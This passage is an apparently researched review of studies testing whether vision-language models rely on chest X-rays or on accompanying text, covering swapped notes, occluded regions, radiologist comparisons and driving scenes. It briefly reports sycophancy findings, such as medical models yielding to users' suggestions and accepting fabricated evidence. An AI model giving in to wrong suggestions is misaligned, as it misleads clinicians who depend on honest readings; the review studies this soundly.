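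The models also stayed confident as their accuracy collapsed. The researchers regard this as a second failure, but that seems too harsh. Suppose notes are right 80% of the time and a reader gives each note's diagnosis 80% confidence. If someone then replaces every note with a false one, the reader will almost always be wrong but still 80% confident, even though that confidence was reasonable before the swap.

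For the 2026 study, Restrepo and colleagues used 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half showing one of five abnormalities. They added GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to the models tested, and also tested MedGemma, a small open model from Google adapted to medicine. The table gives accuracy, scored against the original patient's diagnosis.

| Model | Matching text and film | Text alone | Another patient's film | Another patient's text |
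|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 82% | 17% |
| MedGemma | 76% | 81% | 72% | 28% |

Swapping the film and swapping the text give the same result, although the first looks harmless in the table and the second disastrous. Either swap pairs a film of one class with text of the other, but when the film is swapped, the "correct" answer in the table is still that of the patient the text describes. Scored by the film they were shown, GPT-5 was right in 18% of cases after either swap, and MedGemma in 28%.

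A model that ignored the film and had GPT-5's text-only accuracy would score 83% after the film swap and 17% after the text swap. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored within a percentage point of both figures. Both could interpret films to some extent, so they should at least have followed the film when it was unusually clear, but they seem hardly ever to have done so. Adding the film to the text lowered MedGemma's accuracy.

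The reported negative flip rates after a text swap are 62% for GPT-5, 66% for Gemini 3 Pro and 60% for MedGemma. The 2026 study defines this rate as the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, but the reported figures are too low to fit that definition. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%, so at least 78% of its correct answers (65 of every 83) must have become wrong. The same calculation gives at least 80% for Gemini 3 Pro and 63% for MedGemma. The reported rates fit better as shares of all cases, although GPT-5's 62% is still slightly below the 65-point fall in its accuracy.

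It is also unclear how good the original text was, because Restrepo and colleagues describe it sometimes as clinical history and sometimes as a radiology report. A model that reads films badly should follow a report almost every time, but following the text so closely is much harder to defend if it gave only the reason for the examination.

### Irrelevant reports and reworded prompts

A model that follows the wrong patient's text might still be able to ignore obviously irrelevant text. In the 2026 study's test with five invented earlier reports, GPT-5 lost little accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 86% to 85%, and MedGemma fell from 84% to 80%. The newer MedGemma 1.5 fell from 85% to 71%.

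Four of the five reports in this history described the brain, abdomen, wrist and knee, which a radiologist would ignore, but the fifth described an earlier chest X-ray, which a radiologist might reasonably consider. All five reports were normal when the current X-ray was abnormal, and abnormal when it was normal. GPT-5 wrote the reports, which may have made them easier for GPT-5 to dismiss, though Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well.

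GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can therefore discard text on the wrong subject, yet they follow text that is on the right subject but describes the wrong patient. This mistake is more dangerous than following off-topic text, because a mixed-up chest report looks just like a correct one. Deng and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary photographs, where retrieved passages unrelated to the picture influenced models more when they shared more words with the question.

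The study's four equivalent wordings were a plain question, a role-play, a formal consultation request and a checklist. In the swap experiment, agreement between the answers to these wordings, measured by kappa, was 0.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.65 for MedGemma and 0.42 for MedGemma 1.5. In the experiment with earlier reports, which used somewhat different prompts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both reached about 0.95. Wording is a small problem for the strongest models but a serious one for some weaker ones. If a hospital changed its request template, MedGemma 1.5's diagnoses could change even though the patients had not.

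### The same finding as an image and as words

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used no false text in *MEDSYN*. They collected 452 difficult published cases, most from the New England Journal of Medicine, with evidence such as CT scans, laboratory results and microscope slides. Models received each finding either as the original image or as a summary of what experts had written about it, then chose a final diagnosis from four options.

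All nine models in this comparison did better with the summaries than with the images. On the 398 English cases, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 60% to 75%, and HuatuoGPT-Vision, a small medical model, improved from 39% to 52%. Two senior physicians, who saw the original images and agreed on each answer, scored 72%. The best model working from images, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 65%. GPT-5.2 outscored the physicians only when it used the summaries, which relied on other experts' reading of the images.

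To see how much each finding mattered, Chen and colleagues removed it and measured how far the model's probabilities for the four options moved. They call this Evidence Sensitivity:

S = JSD(p(answer | all evidence), p(answer | all evidence except this finding))

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. If a model used an image as fully as its summary, S would be about the same for both. In three models of about 7 billion parameters, microscope slides had less effect than their summaries in over 70% of cases. For laboratory results and X-rays, the split was more even.

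They also summed the squared differences between the image and text sensitivities and divided the total by the sum of the squared text sensitivities. A model that never responded to images would score 1, and the three models averaged between 0.93 and 0.98. By this measure, the models' sensitivity to the images was barely closer to their sensitivity to the summaries than if they had ignored the images.

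Chen and colleagues conclude that models underweight visual evidence, especially microscopy. Their data support a weaker claim, that images influence these models less than written findings do. A model that reads slides badly gets little evidence from them, so they should have little effect on its answers. The summaries may also be more informative than the slides, because a pathologist's description reflects years of training in what to notice. Most physicians would probably also respond more to a pathologist's report than to the slide. The study could have tested this by giving the two physicians the summaries.

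Removing the medical history and physical examination raised the medical model Lingshu's accuracy from 37% to 44%. HuatuoGPT-Vision gained 3.5 points, and Qwen2.5-VL gained half a point, or two cases. The history may have distracted these models from the images. It also could do little to separate the right option from the wrong ones, because GPT-5 had chosen wrong options that were plausible for that patient. In a clinic, where history rules out many diagnoses, removing it would probably do harm.

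### Inside the models

Hua and colleagues tested whether models follow the wrong source because they don't register the conflict. They used pictures with false captions and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a fact from a model's internal activity. In all four models tested, probes could recover both what the picture showed and what the caption claimed, and by the final layers they could tell almost perfectly whether the two agreed. However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. The conflicts were also obvious, such as a car captioned as a horse. A faint shadow on a medical image that contradicts a clinical note may produce a much weaker signal inside the model.

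How a model organised the two sources did predict its answers. Hua and colleagues grouped cases by the similarity of the model's internal activity and checked whether the groups followed the pictures or the captions. The more closely the groups followed the source the question asked about, compared with the other source, the more accurate the model was (r = 0.94).

The researchers traced part of this to individual attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. In Qwen2.5-VL, some heads promoted the picture's answer and others promoted the caption's, regardless of which source the question asked about. A third kind promoted the answer from whichever source the question asked about, and amplifying one of these heads improved accuracy on most of the datasets. *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) identifies two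 opposing groups of heads in five open models. One group pushes the answer towards a false premise in the question, and the other counteracts that effect.

Images can also override what a model has learned in training. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, showed LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma3 absurd pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and had them complete a sentence. Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a 78% probability of following "The wolf is howling at the". With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across more than 400 such pictures, the completion that fitted common knowledge was more probable than the one that fitted the picture only 27% of the time in LLaVA-NeXT and 24% in Gemma3.

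Ortu and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads, mostly in the last layers, determined whether a model answered from the image or from stored knowledge. In LLaVA-NeXT, the 20 heads that most favoured the image's answer directed about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with under 30% for the 20 that most favoured stored knowledge. Changing how strongly these heads attended to image and text shifted the models' answers. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) goes further and treats vision as the default. Disabling the heads that promote stored knowledge reversed 68–96% of answers based on that knowledge, but at most 7.5% of answers based on the image. A second version of the analysis, which varied the image instead, reversed up to 41% of image-based answers, so the separation is less clean than the first result suggests.

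These results concern the language prior, which a model learns in training, whereas the swapped medical texts were in the prompt. A model can favor an image over its prior and still follow a note that contradicts a chest film. Ortu and colleagues also chose pictures with obvious oddities, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and few abnormalities on a chest film are as obvious.

### Warnings and further training

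Warning a model about the text or telling it to favor the image helps very little. Deng and colleagues' standard prompt already warned that the text might be wrong, and the models still followed the text. Adding an instruction to focus on the image raised accuracy with corrupted text from 29% to 34% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from 51% to 55% for Qwen2-VL. Restrepo and colleagues told models to prioritize the film over the text and saw no meaningful change. Chen and colleagues told their three models to give microscope slides the most weight, which raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points, or one to six cases.

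Changing the procedure is more promising. The separate runs that helped GPT-4o detect mismatched graphs resemble the sequential unmasking that forensic scientists have proposed. But the usefulness of separate runs depends on how well a model can answer from each source alone. A model that reads films with 67% accuracy would report many conflicts caused only by its own mistakes.

Training had a much larger effect. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples that mixed matching, corrupted and irrelevant text with ordinary questions and text-only data. When photographs came with corrupted text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy rose from 29% to 71% and Qwen2-VL's from 51% to 83%. Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks, but on maths LLaVA-NeXT gained less than a percentage point on average across the three kinds of text.

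The training also lowered accuracy with matching text, from 92% to 88% for LLaVA-NeXT and from 93% to 87% for Qwen2-VL. If all text is either matching or corrupted, then by these figures the training raises overall accuracy only when more than about 10% of the text is corrupted for LLaVA-NeXT, or about 15% for Qwen2-VL. Notes that belong to another patient are surely much rarer than that. A hospital that trained its model on a similar proportion of swapped notes could end up with one that passes conflict tests but makes more mistakes on ordinary patients.

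Medical training in general doesn't solve the problem. *EchoBench* (2025), a test of whether medical models give in to users' suggestions, found that some models with medical training did so at rates above 95%. LLaVA-Med 1.5 gave in more than a general model from the LLaVA family, on which it is based, and was less accurate even without suggestions. Another medical model, MedDr, did better, which the researchers attribute to high-quality training on classifying medical images. That is plausible, since a model that gets more information from the image can rely less on the suggestion.

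Resisting text can be a bad sign. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (2026) compared six models on medical images and found that those least prone to invent findings gave in most to pressure from users. The model most resistant to pressure invented more findings than any of the medical models. A model that resists pressure may simply be bad at using new information, including correct information.

### What would an expert do with the wrong note?

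In a swap experiment, the researchers know that the note belongs to someone else, but a clinician doesn't have that knowledge. When a note contradicts the film, either the note is wrong or she has misread the film, and the better she reads films, the more she should suspect the note.

Suppose a note reports a large collection of fluid around the lung, but the film looks clear. Suppose also that one note in 200 belongs to another patient, that half of the patients with a wrong note have clear films, and that a radiologist overlooks a large collection on one film in 1,000. The probability of a mix-up with a clear film is then 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025, and the probability of a correct note with a misread film is 0.995 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The radiologist should therefore put the chance of a mix-up at about 72% and call the ward. A reader that misses a third of such collections should put it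 below 1% and follow the note. GPT-5 was wrong on a third of films when given only the image, although it would presumably do better on large collections.

The same behaviour can therefore be reasonable for the model and negligent for the radiologist. The model's shortcoming in this example is that it reads films badly, and giving them more weight would produce more wrong answers on ordinary cases. This defence works less well for findings that a model can identify correctly from the image alone. Buckley and colleagues' results with misleading vignettes are more worrying because GPT-4V had diagnosed every one of those images correctly without the text.

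Deng and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, and Restrepo and colleagues did not give experts the same conflicts they gave the models. Chen and colleagues tested physicians, but only on cases with accurate evidence. Gemini 3 Pro reversed four fifths of its correct readings when the note was swapped. Radiologists seem very unlikely to reverse that many, but they would probably reverse some, since they report more disease on ambiguous films when the history suggests it. Having a few radiologists read 100 of the swapped pairs would tell us more than testing another dozen models.

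Such a study would also have to let readers say that the note and film don't seem to belong together. That would be the best answer, but Restrepo and colleagues allowed only yes or no. Two newer tests come closer to giving credit for it. In *RADAR* (2026), models judge whether proposed changes to a radiologist's preliminary report agree with the patient's abdominal CT, and experts provide the reference answers. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), a language model judges whether a report agrees with the film. However, the model receives the film only as scores from an image classifier, so the test measures how well it compares two sources, not how well it interprets images.

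A model that gets credit for objecting could object too often. If 20 of 1,000 examinations contain a conflict, a model that performs as GPT-4o did on the graph puzzles with separate runs would catch about 16 of the conflicts and raise about 160 false alarms. Radiologists would soon stop reading the alarms. With the simpler prompt, the model would catch 8 conflicts and raise about 50 false alarms.

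A model that objects to evidence doesn't necessarily make a better decision either. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) tested medical models with fabricated evidence and found replies that explicitly rejected the evidence but still gave the answer it supported. A benchmark that scored only the objection would pass such a model, and a doctor who read only the final diagnosis wouldn't know the model had objected.

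## Tests that alter the image, with radiologists as the reference

A model can answer a question about a film correctly from its language prior alone, by saying yes whenever yes is usually right. Lotfinia and colleagues tested for this by keeping the question fixed and changing only the film. They also had radiologists read some of the altered films, so their study, unlike the text-swap experiments, compares models and experts on the same altered inputs.

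The study has two versions, one from June 2026 and a heavily revised one with model runs up to September. In the June version, a model that was not given the films appeared as accurate as a radiologist. The later version tested mostly the same models on a different, fairer set of cases. Two radiologists read those cases, and both beat every model.

### One question, several films

The later version covers eight systems with publicly available weights. Five are VLMs, which receive the film and the question. Two are controls that receive only the question. One of them is MedGemma-27B, a medical VLM that the researchers ran without an image. The eighth is a classifier that receives only the film and is built on RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on X-rays.

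The researchers asked 2,548 yes-or-no questions. In 452 of them, a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding on the film, so the answer was always yes. Another 1,400 were about findings on other films, of which 650 were present and 750 absent. The remaining 696 were about whether a sentence from a report described the film, and most of those sentences contained a planted error.

If the original film shows pneumonia and the question asks about pneumonia, the changes work like this:

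| Change | What the system receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same-label swap | Another patient's film, also with pneumonia | Still yes |
| Opposite-label swap | Another patient's film, without pneumonia | Now no |
| Occlusion of the marked region | The same film with a black rectangle over the box | Depends on what the rest of the film shows |
| Occlusion elsewhere | The same film with an equally large rectangle in another place | Still yes |
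| Removal | No image, random noise or a photograph of a cat | None, because there is no film to judge |

The researchers calculated two rates from the answers that were correct on the original film. The unrelated-image answer rate is the share that stayed the same after a same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate is the share that changed after an opposite-label swap. A model that changes its answers at random would also have a high flip rate, so the researchers corrected for this by subtracting the share of answers that changed after a same-label swap. They call the result the swap specificity premium.

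For the VLM Gemma-4-26B, the flip rate was 53.6% and the unrelated-image answer rate was 77.7%. The premium is 53.6 − (100 − 77.7), or 31.3 points. The reported value is 30.9 because it includes only cases the model answered under all three conditions. A model that ignores the film scores 0 (0 − 0), one that answers by coin flip also scores 0 (50 − 50), and a perfect reader scores 100 (100 − 0).

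The June version had only the same-label swap, which can't distinguish a perfect reader from a model that ignores the film, because both keep all their answers. Lotfinia and colleagues still treated the 18–25% of correct answers that changed as the share that depended on the image. They acknowledged that an opposite-label swap would complete the test and added it in the later version.

### Which systems used the film

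The table gives the later results in percent, with the premium in percentage points. Balanced accuracy covers only the questions that require the film.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy | Kept after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0 | 61.0 | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
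| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2 | 57.4 | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (film only) | 72.2* | 66.0* | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6 | 48.9 | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9 | 50.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B (text only) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7 | 43.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

*The classifier could not answer the questions about report sentences.

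The researchers sorted the systems into three groups. The first four use the image, Mistral is "unstable", and the last three ignore the image. All eight stayed in the same groups on 1,380 questions about films from a second hospital.

The systems that use the image still kept about half of their correct answers when the new film called for the opposite answer. The RAD-DINO classifier, which has no language model, kept 40%, so much of the problem must be that these systems read films poorly, rather than a language prior. After the opposite-label swap, they changed 67–92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation, but three of the four changed only 2–6% of those about atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A system that finds atelectasis on almost every film will keep answering yes after the swap.

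LLaVA-Med received the films, and all the answers it gave were yes. The label "unstable" doesn't fit Mistral well, because most of its answers were no and it changed only about a tenth of them after either swap, far fewer than the systems that use the image. The researchers ran a compressed version of Mistral and a converted version of LLaVA-Med without comparing either with the original, so the set-up could explain part of this behaviour.

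A positive premium also doesn't prove that a system detected the finding itself. The replacement films matched only on the finding in question, so they could differ in other diseases, tubes and wires, or the type of film. On the 680 questions where all three films had the same view, the systems that use the image had premiums of 16 to 34 points, compared with 23 to 42 overall. Some of their apparent skill may therefore come from recognising portable films, which hospitals take mostly of sicker patients.

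The later version includes no closed commercial models because the researchers needed token probabilities and fixed settings. The June version included GPT-5, which was 65% accurate and kept 75% of its correct answers after a same-label swap, much like the open models. The researchers did not test GPT-5 with the opposite-label swap, so the results provide little evidence of how much the strongest current models depend on the film.

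### How a model without the film scored 55%

The text-only MedGemma-27B was more accurate than two VLMs that received the films. On the 452 films with a box, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points higher than Gemma. Its scores are consistent with answering no about pneumothorax (air around the lung) and yes about everything else. For instance, it got 37 boxed films wrong, the same as the number of boxed films that show a pneumothorax.

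This strategy does not improve balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and so gives equal weight to patients with and without a finding, regardless of their numbers. Excluding the report sentences leaves 1,852 questions, and the finding is present in 1,102 of them. A model that always answers yes is right on 59.5% of these questions, but its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The text-only MedGemma had a balanced accuracy of 49.4%. It could hardly do better, because it received the same question for patients with and without the finding.

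On the 1,976 questions that require the film, every system that uses the image beat the text-only MedGemma in balanced accuracy. Gemma led by 10.4 points, Qwen3-VL by 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5 by 4.6. These gains are small for models built to read images.

Results on the report sentences show the opposite bias. Gemma and Qwen3-VL were about 29 points more accurate than the text-only MedGemma, but their balanced accuracy was within a point of MedGemma's. Most of the sentences were wrong, so a model could achieve high accuracy by rejecting nearly all of them.

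The text-only MedGemma trailed Gemma by 5.7 points on all questions in the June version and by 14.1 in the later one. A change in scoring explains part of the difference. Both versions include 100 normal films, for which the correct answer was yes in June. In the later version, the researchers asked whether these films showed any acute abnormality, so the correct answer was no. A model that answers yes in both versions would lose 100 correct answers, or about 4 points of accuracy, which is most of the text-only model's drop from 60.1% to 55.3%.

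### Answering about a film that isn't there

Asadi and colleagues found that leading models keep most of their benchmark accuracy without images. Lotfinia and colleagues found that models differ a lot in how they behave without a film, and that their behaviour depends on what replaces the film. When Gemma received no image, it declined to answer every question about a finding. When it received a photograph of a cat, it declined 1,599 of 1,852 times, usually with the reply "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

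Qwen3-VL's answers were less cautious. With the cat or random noise in place of the film, it always answered no. With no image, it answered yes to 30.5% of the questions, reporting hundreds of findings without a film. It still gave the right answer to 64% of the questions it had answered correctly with the film.

Removing the image is nevertheless a poor way to measure how much a model uses it. Two models that use a real image equally well can lose very different amounts of accuracy without one. A model that refuses to answer loses all its accuracy, while a model that answers yes by default loses little if most of the correct answers are yes. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a study of Italian medical questions by Felizzi and colleagues, in which a blank image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 27.9% and that of three other models by 2.4–8.5%. The gap could reflect how each model responds when it has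 no usable image.

Comparing a real image with an uninformative one may be more useful in training. *ViCoR* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how a model would change if trained on an example with its original image and with an average of all the images. Examples score higher when the difference is large, and those that a model can learn from the text alone score low. In one test, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 65.5% on four medical benchmarks after training on the highest-scoring fifth of the examples, compared with 62.3% after training on all of them. The researchers also report that the method made models depend more on the image.

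### Hiding the evidence

A model's answer can depend on the image but not on the part that shows the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues tested for this by covering the box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding. The share of correct answers that changed, which they call the causal grounding rate, was 33.5% for MedGemma-1.5, 29.8% for Gemma, 17.5% for Qwen3-VL and 6.3% for the RAD-DINO classifier.

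Some of these answers changed simply because a black rectangle is unusual on an X-ray. As a control, the researchers put a rectangle of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. This changed 9.6% of Gemma's correct answers, so about 20 percentage points of the original effect depended on where the rectangle was. The corresponding figure was 18 points for MedGemma-1.5 and only 4 for Qwen3-VL. Gemma's figure rises to 27 points when the control rectangle is in a far corner of the film, but the mirror-image position is the better test because a corner often contains no part of the lungs.

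A system can have a low rate and still use the film. The RAD-DINO classifier's only input is the film, yet it kept 94% of its correct answers when a rectangle covered the marked region. It may rely on features spread across the whole film. The rectangle can also convey information about what it covers. The classifier kept 99% of its correct answers about enlarged hearts, perhaps because a rectangle drawn to fit an enlarged heart still shows how large the heart is.

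Many of the boxes also did not cover the main location of the finding, according to two radiologists who rated 120 of them. One accepted 58 and the other accepted 47. Both accepted every box around an enlarged heart, but each accepted at most one of the 15 for oedema, fluid that usually spreads through both lungs. MedGemma-1.5 changed 70% of its correct answers about oedema when the box was covered. This may not show that it relied on the right part of the image, because oedema was also the finding for which a rectangle in the wrong place changed the most answers. However, a mirrored rectangle can hide real evidence when the fluid is on both sides. In 176 of the 452 cases, the finding had at least one other box, which stayed visible.

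The researchers now say that their comparison of portable and standard films does not show that the systems use images less for sicker patients. In June, they had reported that the image-using systems relied least on the marked region in portable films, and warned that these came from the sickest patients. In the later version, Gemma shows the largest gap, changing 21% of its correct answers on portable-style films and 72% on standard ones. But the two kinds of film show different mixes of findings, and enlarged hearts, which are easy to box, are more common on the standard ones.

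They also reversed a conclusion about confidence. In the June version, Gemma's average confidence was 97.5% for correct answers that changed under the rectangle and 45.6% for its other correct answers, so high confidence seemed to signal that a model had used the evidence. But the second group included correct "no" answers, for which the researchers seem to have recorded the probability of "yes", so a very confident "no" would look like very low confidence. The later version compares only correct "yes" answers on boxed films and uses the probability of the answer given. Gemma's average confidence is then 97.9% for the answers that changed and 99.7% for the others, so a doctor can't use it to tell whether the model relied on the marked region.

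### Eighty hard cases and two hundred balanced ones

Three radiologists with 6 to 10 years of experience, Sebastian Ziegelmayer, Lisa Adams and Tri-Thien Nguyen, took part in the reader study. All three are co-authors, but they didn't see the labels or the models' answers while reading. They answered the same yes-or-no questions as the models, without any clinical history.

As the reference reader in June, Ziegelmayer answered 65 of 80 cases correctly, and the text-only MedGemma answered 67. Lotfinia and colleagues reported that the two were statistically indistinguishable, but with so few cases, the confidence interval ran from a 10-point advantage for the radiologist to a 15-point advantage for the model. Adams answered only 47 correctly. Including the films with rectangles, she and Ziegelmayer agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.224 over 240 answers.

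The June version describes these cases as balanced across findings and views. The later version adds that all 80 had the finding, that the researchers chose them based on how four VLMs had answered them, and that 28 were cases that at most one of the four got right. For the later version, the researchers also assembled 200 new cases, half of them with the finding, and did not select these based on the models' answers.

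| Reader | 80 cases, finding always present | 200 cases, finding present in half |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegelmayer | 81.3% | Did not read |
| Nguyen | 73.8% | 86.0% |
| Adams | 58.8% | 82.0% |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 83.8% | About 50% (calculated) |
| LLaVA-Med, always yes | 100% | About 50% (calculated) |

The new cases made answering yes to every question no better than guessing. LLaVA-Med had outscored every radiologist on the first set by answering this way, without distinguishing one film from another. The text-only MedGemma answered yes to 176 of the 200 questions, so it must also have scored about 50%.

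The new positive cases were also easier for the radiologists. Adams recognised the finding in 59% of the 80 hard cases and 90% of the 100 new positive ones, while Nguyen recognised it in 74% and 86%. Choosing cases that VLMs get wrong seems to have selected films that are hard for people too. The difficulty of a film doesn't affect a text-only model, because the question is the same whether a shadow is faint or obvious. The new set may be slightly too easy, since the researchers removed the 80 hard cases before drawing its positive cases from the rest.

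On the balanced cases, the eight systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%, and each was significantly less accurate than both radiologists. The systems that use the image caught findings about as often as the radiologists did, but they gave more false alarms. They answered yes in 40–49% of the cases without the finding, compared with 14% for Nguyen and 26% for Adams, the two radiologists. Some of this gap may come from image quality, because the radiologists viewed images with about five times as many pixels as those the models received.

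The radiologists never took the swap test, but we can estimate their swap premium, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 on the replacement films. On the balanced cases, the same calculation gives 72 for Nguyen and 64 for Adams. The best system's 73% accuracy corresponds to about 46. If the replacement films were about as difficult as the balanced cases, the radiologists' answers would probably have depended on the film much more than any system's did.

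Nguyen and Adams gave the same answer on 81% of the balanced cases, with a kappa of 0.620. They agreed much less about why models fail. In June, a radiologist classified most of the errors reviewed as ambiguous cases or cases with a plausible confounder, rather than clear failures of the model. In the later version, Nguyen and Adams each classified 22 cases by the likely cause of the answer and chose the same cause in only seven. Their agreement was hardly better than chance, which gives little reason to trust the June classification.

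### How radiologists responded to the black rectangle

Nguyen and Adams also read the 100 positive cases with a rectangle over the marked region. The table shows how many of their correct answers changed, and the range for the three VLMs that use the image. The second column includes only cases where Nguyen judged that the rectangle covered the main location of the finding.

| Reader | Changed, all positive cases | Changed, accurate boxes only |
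|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | 38% | 62% |
| Adams | 13% | 24% |
| Three VLMs | 21–28% | 19–36% |

Across all the positive cases, the VLMs fell between the two experts. By this measure, their reliance on the marked region is within the human range, but that range is so wide that falling within it is easy. On the cases that both had answered correctly, the VLMs were not significantly different from Nguyen, but the share of answers they changed was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than Adams's. It is unclear which expert a model should match, and accuracy doesn't settle the question because Nguyen and Adams were similarly accurate on the full films.

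Both radiologists changed their answers much more often when the box was accurate, as expected if they use the evidence inside it. The range for the VLMs widened but didn't clearly move up, and its lower end fell below both radiologists' rates. This could mean the models rely less on the finding itself, but Nguyen's result comes from only 45 films. Nguyen also rated the boxes after reading the films, so the ratings may favour places where Nguyen had already looked. This bias can't fully explain the pattern, since Adams rated none of the boxes and her rate nearly doubled too.

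The two radiologists probably differed partly because of their instructions, which were to give their best judgement from the rest of the film if a rectangle covered the region they needed. One radiologist might answer no because nothing abnormal is visible, while another might infer the hidden finding from what surrounds it. In the June study, Adams gave the same answers with the rectangles as without them, as would a reader who always infers what they cover. Rectangles also appeared only on films with the finding, so anyone who noticed this could have answered yes without looking further.

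A rectangle over the wrong part of the film had little effect. In this mirror-image control, which left the marked region visible, Nguyen kept 91% of the correct answers and the three VLMs kept 89–90%. The control is needed for people as well as models, because 9% of Nguyen's correct answers still changed.

A better experiment would edit the finding out and leave the rest of the film looking natural, so that neither a model nor a radiologist could infer anything from the presence of a box. Such edits could also remove diffuse findings such as oedema, which no single box can cover.

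### Adding the report back

Lotfinia and colleagues gave the models almost no text, but in a hospital a film often comes with a report. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured how a report changes a model's response to the image. They asked 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest films, this time letting the model, MedGemma-27B, see the film. Then they swapped the film for another, nearly always from the same patient at a different time, and kept the question and the report the same.

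The new film changed the model's answer in 20.9% of trials without the report, but in only 4.3% with it. Two sizes of Qwen3.5 and a LLaVA model also changed their answers less often with the report, by 13 to 20 percentage points.

The finding differed between the two films in only 21% of trials, according to labels taken from their reports. A perfect reader without the report would therefore have changed about 21% of its answers, almost exactly as many as MedGemma did. But many of MedGemma's changes were wrong. In 800 trials where people who read the reports confirmed that the finding differed, the model answered correctly for the new film 52% of the time without the original report and 38% with it.

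The image still had some influence when there was a report. The researchers also measured the model's log-odds of answering yes. Without the report, changing the film shifted the log-odds by 2.31 on average, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 10. With the report, the average shift was 0.69, a factor of about 2. The image's effect was therefore 70% smaller on this scale, and most of the remaining shifts were too small to change the answer.

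An ideal observer would also respond less to the image when it has the report, because the report and the original film contain largely the same evidence. In a smaller test with one question per film, the answer changed in 10.3% of cases without a report and 1.4% with one. Neutral text of the same length lowered the rate only to 8.2%. Deleting the sentences about the finding from the report raised the rate to 11.6%, so the model was mainly responding to the sentences that answered the question.

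The model responded less appropriately to doubts about the report's reliability. When Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues warned it that the report might be wrong or might not describe the film, it changed its answer in 1.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% without the warning. A radiologist told that the report might belong to a different film would presumably examine the one in front of her more closely. She would also have the report's date, which the model was not given.

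Adding the film to the report lowered the model's balanced accuracy from 77% to 72%. The correct answers came from the same reports, so a model that noticed something on the film that the report had missed would be marked wrong. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the image misled the model. No radiologist labelled the films independently, so the experiment can't show how often the model was wrong to follow the report.

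## Evidence from driving, damage assessment and content moderation

The medical results may not apply to other high-stakes fields, because text can have a different role there. A referral note and a chest film are both evidence about the same patient. In driving, a passenger who says "turn right here" is stating a wish, which is little help in judging whether a cyclist is in the way. In content moderation, the caption on a meme can change what the picture means.

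### Answering questions about the road

A driver should normally trust her eyes over any text about what is on the road, because the scene changes by the second. The obvious experts to compare models with are experienced drivers and driving instructors.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, used a benchmark called DriveBench to test 12 models on questions about 200 road scenes. They degraded the images in 15 ways, including fog, motion blur and camera failure, and also tried completely black images. One set of multiple-choice questions asked whether another road user was turning left, turning right or going straight, and another asked what the car itself would do next. The table shows the share of correct answers.

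| Reader | Other road user, clear image | Other road user, black image | Own car, clear image | Own car, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | Not tested | 69.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |

GPT-4o answered questions about other road users as accurately with a black image as with a clear one. But some answers could be guessed without the image. LLaVA-1.5 seems to have scored 50% by always answering "going ahead", so 50% is a fairer baseline than the 33% expected from random guessing. The questions also named the camera and the object's position in the frame, and a car in the middle of the rear view is probably travelling in the same direction as the car carrying the camera. With a clear image, GPT-4o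 beat the "going ahead" strategy by only 9 percentage points, whereas people beat it by 43.

The questions about the car itself are weaker evidence. Guessing would score 25%, and most of these models scored close to that even with a clear image. Their accuracy had little room to fall, so a small drop doesn't show that they ignored the image.

GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, graded the answers to open-ended questions out of 100. GPT-4o's answers about what the car should do averaged 75.8 with clear images and 73.2 with black ones. Advice such as keeping a safe distance suits almost any scene, so it can score well without being based on the picture. Explanations can also score well this way. Given a black image, Qwen2-VL-72B wrote that an object appeared to be moving forward and showed no visible sign of turning. The grader gave this 75, the same as the model's answer with the real picture.

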